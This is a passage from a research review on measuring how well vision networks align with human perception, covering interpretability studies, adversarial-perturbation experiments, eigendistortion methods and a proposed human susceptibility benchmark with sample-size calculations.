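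### Whether agreement makes networks easier to interpret

After AligNet training, plots of a network's representations are much tidier, with animals, food and furniture in separate groups. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe the result as more interpretable, but these groupings don't show that people can understand what individual parts of the network respond to.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) tested this with 377 people and six vision transformers. The study used sparse autoencoders to break each network's activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated it, with maps of where it responded, and an image synthesised to activate it. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. Others described in words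 what the feature represented.

On the clicking task, where chance is 50 and the maximum is 100, an ordinary transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 86. DINOv2 scored 71, although people were more confident describing its features than those of any other network. Neither accuracy on ImageNet nor performance on two other visual tasks predicted how well people understood a network's features.

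Agreement with people about coarse similarity on THINGS predicted interpretability, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for clicking and 0.85 for descriptions. On Levels, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.60, which were not statistically significant with only six networks. Neither agreement about fine similarity nor reliance on the same parts of a picture as people was reliably related to interpretability. The best predictor was a simpler property, the size of the area of the picture that features responded to. People understood features better when this area was small, with correlations of 0.91 for clicking and 0.99 for how well descriptions fitted the pictures.

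The link between coarse similarity and interpretability is fragile. Colin and colleagues tested five measures of agreement with people against three measures of interpretability, and the significant results had p-values of 0.03 to 0.04, which is weak evidence after 15 tests. The AligNet paper's figures also conflict with it. Both papers tested SigLIP, DINOv2 and two sizes of transformer trained on labelled photographs. In the clicking task, the larger label-trained transformer did best, followed by the smaller one, SigLIP and DINOv2. The AligNet paper's scores for coarse agreement before alignment training put the four in the reverse order, on both THINGS and Levels. The label-trained transformers may have been trained differently in the two studies, or the researchers may have calculated similarity differently. Either way, the relationship seems to depend on details that should not matter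 if coarse agreement itself makes features understandable.

None of the six networks had been trained toward human judgments, so the study cannot show what such training does. Muttenthaler and colleagues have released their aligned networks, so researchers could measure the effect directly by running the same two tasks on a network before and after AligNet training.

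## Human susceptibility as a test of alignment

Fitting networks to human judgments can make the wrong network look like the best model of human vision, so researchers also need tests of alignment that involve no fitting. At the end of their 2023 paper, Veerabadran and colleagues suggested using people's susceptibility to adversarial perturbations "as a diagnostic of that alignment". Elsayed and Mozer repeated the idea in January 2024, writing that such measurements could help judge how well various architectures align with people. Neither text specifies which pictures to use, how to calculate a score or what score would be good. A limited search in October 2026 found no benchmark built on the proposal, though several groups have developed related methods.

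The idea is appealing because the network's own gradient determines the test pictures. The gradient shows which small changes raise the network's "cat" score, and people can then judge whether those changes make a picture look more like a cat.

### Strength and agreement

"Susceptibility" could refer to two measurements. Strength is how far the perturbations made with a network shift people's choices. Agreement is whether the network and people respond to the same perturbations, and to the same degree. Suppose four perturbations shift people's choices by 1, 3, 6 and 10 percentage points. A network whose choices shift by 4, 12, 24 and 40 points is four times as sensitive as people, yet the correlation between its shifts and theirs is 1. For a network whose choices shift by 35, 30, 30 and 35 points, the correlation is only 0.15.

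A network can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Some networks could predict how macaque neurons would respond to other networks' pictures but could not drive those neurons with their own. If people resemble macaques, these networks would have high agreement and low strength.

The published figures allow a rough index of strength. At ε = 2, people chose the picture that matched the perturbation on 52% of trials, and a network not used in the attack chose it on 85.3%, so

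(52 − 50) / (85.3 − 50) ≈ 0.06

People's shift was therefore about 6% as large as the network's, which gives an index of 0.06. Sampling error in the human figure alone means the index could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.09. The index also depends on which network is in the denominator. If that network had been harder to fool and had scored 70%, the same human answers would have given 0.10. Because the attack used six networks together, the index cannot be used to rank them.

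Sensitivity can also be compared by how large a perturbation people need before they follow it as often as a network does at ε = 2, which is 85.3% of the time. People's bias averaged only 5–7 points over the four budgets, so even at ε = 16 they must have been well short of that rate, and would need more than eight times the network's budget to reach it. Gaziv and colleagues found a factor of about two for adversarially trained networks, though with a different task.

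The published figures for agreement are the rank correlations of 0.13 to 0.29 between people and a network, reported without a noise ceiling. Agreement takes less work to measure for many networks, because researchers can collect human answers to one set of pictures and then run any number of networks on it, whereas measuring strength requires new human answers for every network.

### Distortions that people should and should not notice

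The nearest existing method is older than the proposal. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, calculated which small changes to a photograph a model is most and least sensitive to, then tested whether people notice the same ones. Let J be the table of derivatives that gives how fast each of the model's activities changes with each pixel value. A small change of fixed size in direction u then alters the activities by

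d(u) = ‖Ju‖ = √(uᵀJᵀJu)

If every activity carries the same amount of random noise, the smallest change an ideal observer of those activities could detect is proportional to 1/d(u). The directions in which d(u) is largest and smallest are eigenvectors of JᵀJ, the Fisher information matrix, which is why they are called eigendistortions.

For an image of 150,528 values, this matrix would have nearly 23 billion entries. To avoid storing it, the researchers started with random noise and repeatedly multiplied the noise by the matrix, which magnifies the most sensitive direction until little else remains. A variant of the calculation finds the least sensitive direction.

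1. Show a photograph and a distorted copy in random order, for one second each, and ask which looked more distorted.
2. Repeat this 120 times for each distortion, adjusting its amount according to the person's answers.
3. Estimate the threshold T, the amount at which the person picks the distorted copy 75% of the time.
4. Average the following score over people and photographs:

D = ln(T for the least noticeable distortion / T for the most noticeable distortion)

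If people need 20 times as much of the supposedly least noticeable distortion, D is ln 20, or about 3.0. A model that is equally sensitive in every direction should score about zero. However, D uses only people's measured thresholds, so a model that predicted a ratio of 20 and one that predicted 1,000 would both score 3.0 if people's ratio was 20.

Berardino and colleagues used six layers of VGG16, a convolutional network trained to name objects, to compute distortions of six photographs, then tested how easily ten people could see them. The early layers predicted people's sensitivity better than the deeper ones. In deeper layers, the "most noticeable" distortions were easier to see, but the "least noticeable" ones generally were too. Metamers from late layers show the same fault, since a change that is obvious to people barely affects the network's activity.

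Testing many models this way takes many distortions, because each model needs two of its own for every photograph. A later method compares models in pairs, which takes 90 distortions per photograph for ten models. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, reduced this to two, however many models there are. For a pair of distortions u and v, each model has a log ratio of sensitivities:

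log [d(u) / d(v)]

The method searches for the pair of distortions that makes these ratios vary most between models. For example, model A might be four times as sensitive to u as to v, model B equally sensitive to both, and model C four times as sensitive to v as to u. Their log ratios would be 1.39, 0 and −1.39. If people are three times as sensitive to u as to v, their log ratio is 1.10, which is closest to A's. Researchers could then drop the models farthest from people, compute a new pair of distortions for the rest, and repeat. Dropping half the models each round would reduce 16 models to one in four rounds, using eight distortions per photograph.

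Feather and her co-authors used the method to compare networks with one another. AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured, high-contrast parts of a photograph, while ResNet-50 was more sensitive to changes in smooth parts. Training on pictures with altered textures, which raises a network's shape bias, did not remove this difference. Adversarial training had a much larger effect. When the comparison included adversarially trained versions of both designs, the networks differed mainly by type of training. Ordinary networks were more sensitive to what looks like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained ones were more sensitive to smooth changes in colour and to shading around edges. Shape bias and sensitivity to small changes are therefore separate properties and need separate tests.

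For four simple models of early vision, they scaled each pair of distortions so that the model was equally sensitive to both. They then looked at a few pictures to judge whether both distortions were equally visible, without measuring people's thresholds. The most complete model and the simplest one seemed closest to human vision. But in the 2017 experiment, which did measure thresholds, the simplest of the same four models predicted people worst, so looking at a few pictures is apparently not a reliable way to compare the models.

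These methods also differ from the proposal because the question "Which looks more distorted?" tests whether people can see a change, not whether it suggests a particular class to them. The calculation also describes the model's response only to images very close to the original photograph, so it may be wrong at a budget of 8 or 16 if that response bends sharply.

### Where an attack changes the picture

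In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure whose name suggests the test Veerabadran and colleagues had in mind, but it works differently. Linsley's team attacked 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, searching for the smallest L2 change to each photograph that altered the network's label. They then correlated each perturbation with the photograph's ClickMe map, which shows the parts people consider important. A high correlation means the attack mainly changes the parts people use, such as a monkey's face.

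More accurate networks needed larger perturbations (rank correlation 0.70), but their perturbations matched the human maps less well (−0.53). A large transformer with 89.6% accuracy on ImageNet had an average correlation of −0.15 with the maps, compared with 0.38 for a convolutional network with 79.0% accuracy.

No one looked at the attacked pictures as part of this measure. A perturbation could therefore score well by covering a cat's face with noise that people ignore. A faint outline of a truck on an empty wall could bias people toward "truck" and still score badly. Of the two main designs, convolutional networks scored higher on average than transformers, but when Veerabadran and colleagues had people compare perturbations from both directly, people preferred the transformers'. The studies used different networks and attacks, and visible edges may explain some of that preference. Even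 so, we can't rely on a perturbation's location to predict its effect on people.

### A workable protocol

A usable test of strength could start from Experiment 4, the best controlled of the existing designs.

1. Choose photographs that contain none of the target classes, and choose pairs of target classes, such as "cat" and "truck".
2. With each network separately, use the same attack to make one version of the photograph toward each class, at L∞ budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16.
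3. Show people the two versions and ask which looks more like a cat on half of the trials, and which looks more like a truck on the other half.
4. Calculate the perceptual bias for each network at each budget.

Half of the class pairs should be similar, such as "cat" and "dog". Experiment 4 did not include such pairs. Researchers should report results for similar and dissimilar pairs separately.

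One attack may change every pixel value by the full ε while another leaves many values untouched, so the researchers should also report the average size of the change. They should publish the bias at all four values of ε, because a network could rank first at ε = 2 and last at ε = 16.

**Controls.** Three extra kinds of picture would help to interpret a score:

- a mirrored perturbation, which shows how far people favour any visible change;
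- a faint copy of a real cat photograph, scaled to the same budget, which shows what simple blending achieves;
- a perturbation from an adversarially trained network, which should have a clear effect at the larger budgets if the procedure works.

**Lapses.** People sometimes answer without looking. If they do this on a share ℓ of trials and guess at random, their measured bias is (1 − ℓ) times the true one, so

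true bias = measured bias / (1 − ℓ)

Trials with an obvious answer give an estimate of the lapse rate, ℓ. A person who guesses is wrong half the time, so a 2% error rate on these trials implies that ℓ is 4%. Correcting for this would raise a measured bias of 2.00 points only to 2.08. Excluding people who make such errors, as Veerabadran and colleagues did, also removes the data needed for the correction. People may also give up and guess more often when comparing two almost identical omelettes than when comparing a cat and a dog, in which case the estimate of ℓ would be too low. If every participant sees pictures from all the networks in random order, lapses shrink each network's bias by about the same factor, so the networks' ranking stays the same.

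### How many answers the test needs

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a true rate p, the number of independent answers is

n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

| True rate of choosing the matching picture | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 57% | 400 |
| 61% | 160 |

An experiment with only 2,500 answers would detect a true rate of 52% about half the time, because that rate lies just two standard errors above chance. Answers from the same person are also not fully independent, so more answers are needed. If people's true biases differ by about five points, roughly what the published statistics suggest, and each person answers 24 trials at ε = 2, the number needed rises from 4,900 to about 6,000 answers, or 250 people.

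Ranking networks is much harder than detecting an effect. In separate tests, people followed perturbations from convolutional networks on 51.5% of trials and those from transformers on 52.5%. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take about 39,000 answers for each kind of network. If the roughly 380 participants split the usual 96 trials evenly between the two kinds, the experiment had about a 50% chance of detecting such a difference. Its p-value of 0.062 is therefore poor evidence that the two kinds influence people equally.

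In the direct comparison, people picked the transformer's picture on about 61% of trials. Only 160 answers are needed to distinguish that rate from chance, but the experiment did not ask about a second class, so people may have just preferred clearer edges. Researchers could test this by showing the same two "cat" pictures and asking on half of the trials which looks more like a truck. If people prefer the transformer's picture 61% of the time for "cat" and 50% for "truck", about 320 answers to each question would establish the difference. If they still prefer it 58% of the time for "truck", only three percentage points of the preference are specific to cats, and detecting that difference would take about 4,200 answers to each question. The researchers should also repeat the comparison with pictures altered toward "truck", in case clearer edges suggest trucks more than cats.

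Direct comparisons can be combined into a ranking by giving each network a score s, such that

P(people prefer network 1's picture) = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁))

A preference of 61% corresponds to a score difference of 0.45. If people prefer A to B and B to C at that rate, the formula predicts that they will prefer A to C 71% of the time. A result far from 71% would mean that no single scale describes these networks. Testing all 45 pairs of ten networks, with 640 answers per pair, would take 28,800 answers, fewer than the 37,344 that participants gave in Experiment 4.

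A test of agreement would use fewer pictures than the existing data, with more people judging each. If the true bias varies between pictures by five points, collecting about 180 answers per picture instead of the existing 24 would raise the highest possible correlation from 0.44 to 0.8. Testing 200 pictures at one budget would then take about 36,000 answers. The pictures should be made with several networks, and each network's score should exclude the pictures made with it, because the attack ensures that it responds strongly to those. Researchers should measure a network's response by the change in its class scores before softmax, because at larger budgets an ordinary network picks the predicted answer almost every time, and its choices then vary too little between pictures to correlate with people's answers.

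Before collecting people's answers, researchers can run simulations like those of Avitan and Golan to check whether a susceptibility test would identify the right network. The test can use each network as it is, so it avoids the errors that flexible fitting causes. It could still fail because the human signal is so weak, and the simulations would show how many answers are enough.

### Drawing the answer into the picture

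A large enough perturbation can draw a cat on the omelette. Everyone would then choose that picture, and the network would get a perfect score. When an ordinary attack on a classifier produces this result, the score is at least partly deserved, because the network's gradient must contain a good deal of information about what cats look like. The score is misleading when the cat comes from something other than the network, such as an image generator the attacker uses to keep pictures realistic. Everyone running the test should therefore use the same plain attack on pixel values.

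The test should also include a naming task in which people see single altered pictures and may answer "none of these". Once people start to name the target class, the influence at that budget is no longer subtle. Small budgets are not a complete safeguard, because a faint image of a cat might sway people even at ε = 2. The blended photographs would show how much of a network's score such an image could produce.

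### Training a network to pass

Developers could also train a network to score well without making it see as people do. Work by Berardino and colleagues suggests how this might happen. They trained several models to predict human ratings of distorted pictures, then tested the models on new ratings. A convolutional network with 436,908 adjustable values reached a correlation of 0.86 with the human ratings, and a model with only 12, built to imitate the relay between the eye and the cortex, reached 0.82. But when 19 people viewed the two models' eigendistortions, the small model predicted the viewers' sensitivity much better. The convolutional network did somewhat worse than early layers of VGG16, which had never learned from human ratings.

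In the 2023 study of attacks, the networks with the highest adversarial alignment had been trained with Harmonization, which trains a network's gradient to match ClickMe maps. The test also used ClickMe maps, comparing them with attacks, which follow the gradient too. The networks had learned almost exactly what the test measured, so their high scores do not show that people would respond to the attacks.

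A susceptibility test is partly protected against this because it computes new pictures from each finished network. As with the eigendistortions, a model that has merely learned to do well on a fixed set of ratings can still fail on pictures computed from its own weaknesses. The protection is incomplete. Reznik and colleagues found that adversarial training makes perturbations more effective on people without making the network agree with people about where categories end. The test would be harder to pass by a shortcut if it measured agreement as well as strength, and used classes and photographs that developers have not seen. A high score should still count as evidence of only one kind of similarity.

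### Replacing people with other networks

A perturbation that fools many networks may not affect people, so testing on other networks is not a safe shortcut, even though human experiments are slow. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against a similar shortcut. It studies attacks that can change each pixel by any amount, recolouring a photograph or partly regenerating it with a diffusion model (a type of image generator). The developers of such attacks often claim that people will not notice the changes.

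Each of 346 people rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The alterations targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to rate the photographs.

| Attack | Method | Success against the network | People's mean rating | Altered pictures GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts all colours | 14% | −1.06 | 89% |
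| cAdv | Recolours regions | 31% | −1.67 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours regions | 92% | −1.69 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 45% | −1.39 | 89% |
| AdvPP | Diffusion model | 8% | −0.52 | 29% |
| ACA | Diffusion model | 43% | −1.16 | 61% |

Real photographs averaged between 0.59 and 1.03, so people noticed all six attacks. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success against the network does not correlate with how well an attack escapes people's notice. However, the rank correlation in the table is −0.83, so the attacks that fooled the network most often tended to be the easiest to see. Six attacks are too few to establish that trend, but these results give no reason to treat success against a network as a sign that people won't notice an attack. The researchers also tested the altered pictures on four other networks and found almost no relation between how widely an attack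 transferred and how visible it was.

This evidence concerns whether people notice a change. The weak picture-by-picture correlations in the omelette experiments are more relevant to whether a change makes people lean toward a class, and they too suggest that a network's response is a poor guide to a person's. The human test is not very expensive. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that a study with 50 participants, who give some 5,000 ratings between them, costs about £215. If a paired choice takes about as long as a rating, testing one network at ε = 2 would cost a few hundred pounds. Researchers would have to invite more people than they need, because only 346 of the 599 people invited completed the study and passed its checks. GPT-4o cost about $5 per attack, but it missed most of the pictures from AdvPP, which people also found the hardest attack to spot. A chat model could therefore screen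 out obvious failures before a human study but could not replace it.

*SCOOTER* also uses a statistical method that a susceptibility test should adopt, because failing to find a difference between two sets of ratings does not show that they are equal. The researchers used the ratings from their first three experiments to choose a margin of 0.2 rating points, then required evidence for each of the six attacks that the true difference was smaller than that margin. By that standard, the comparison of convolutional networks and transformers was inconclusive, since its 95% confidence interval ran from no difference to two points, as large as the whole human effect at ε = 2.

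### Whether human weaknesses are worth copying

A scientist who wants a model of human vision should welcome a network that shares people's mistakes, but an engineer building a system to read road signs may not. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that making networks more human-like will not solve the problem of adversarial attacks, because many of the pictures that fooled their best network also fooled people. They used tiny pictures and few raters, but their general point holds because matching people can give a network at most human robustness.

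One reply is that engineers can use human susceptibility as a measurement without making it a training target. They can use it to learn whether a network relies on the same evidence as people, then decide which human traits they want. A network could use the shape of a muzzle, as people do, and still be more consistent than people under time pressure or in poor light. Researchers would have to test whether greater similarity to people also makes a network more secure, a relationship that *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes as poorly understood.

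The 2023 study of attacks gives a more positive reason to want shared weaknesses. If an attack can succeed only by changing the features that people use, people are more likely to notice the alteration. This helps when someone can see that a road sign looks damaged, or can compare the picture with the original. But shared weaknesses could do harm when a person is the only check on the system and the altered picture looks natural, because the attack would then mislead both. A susceptibility test that records only which picture people choose cannot distinguish these cases. For security purposes, it should also record whether they noticed any alteration.
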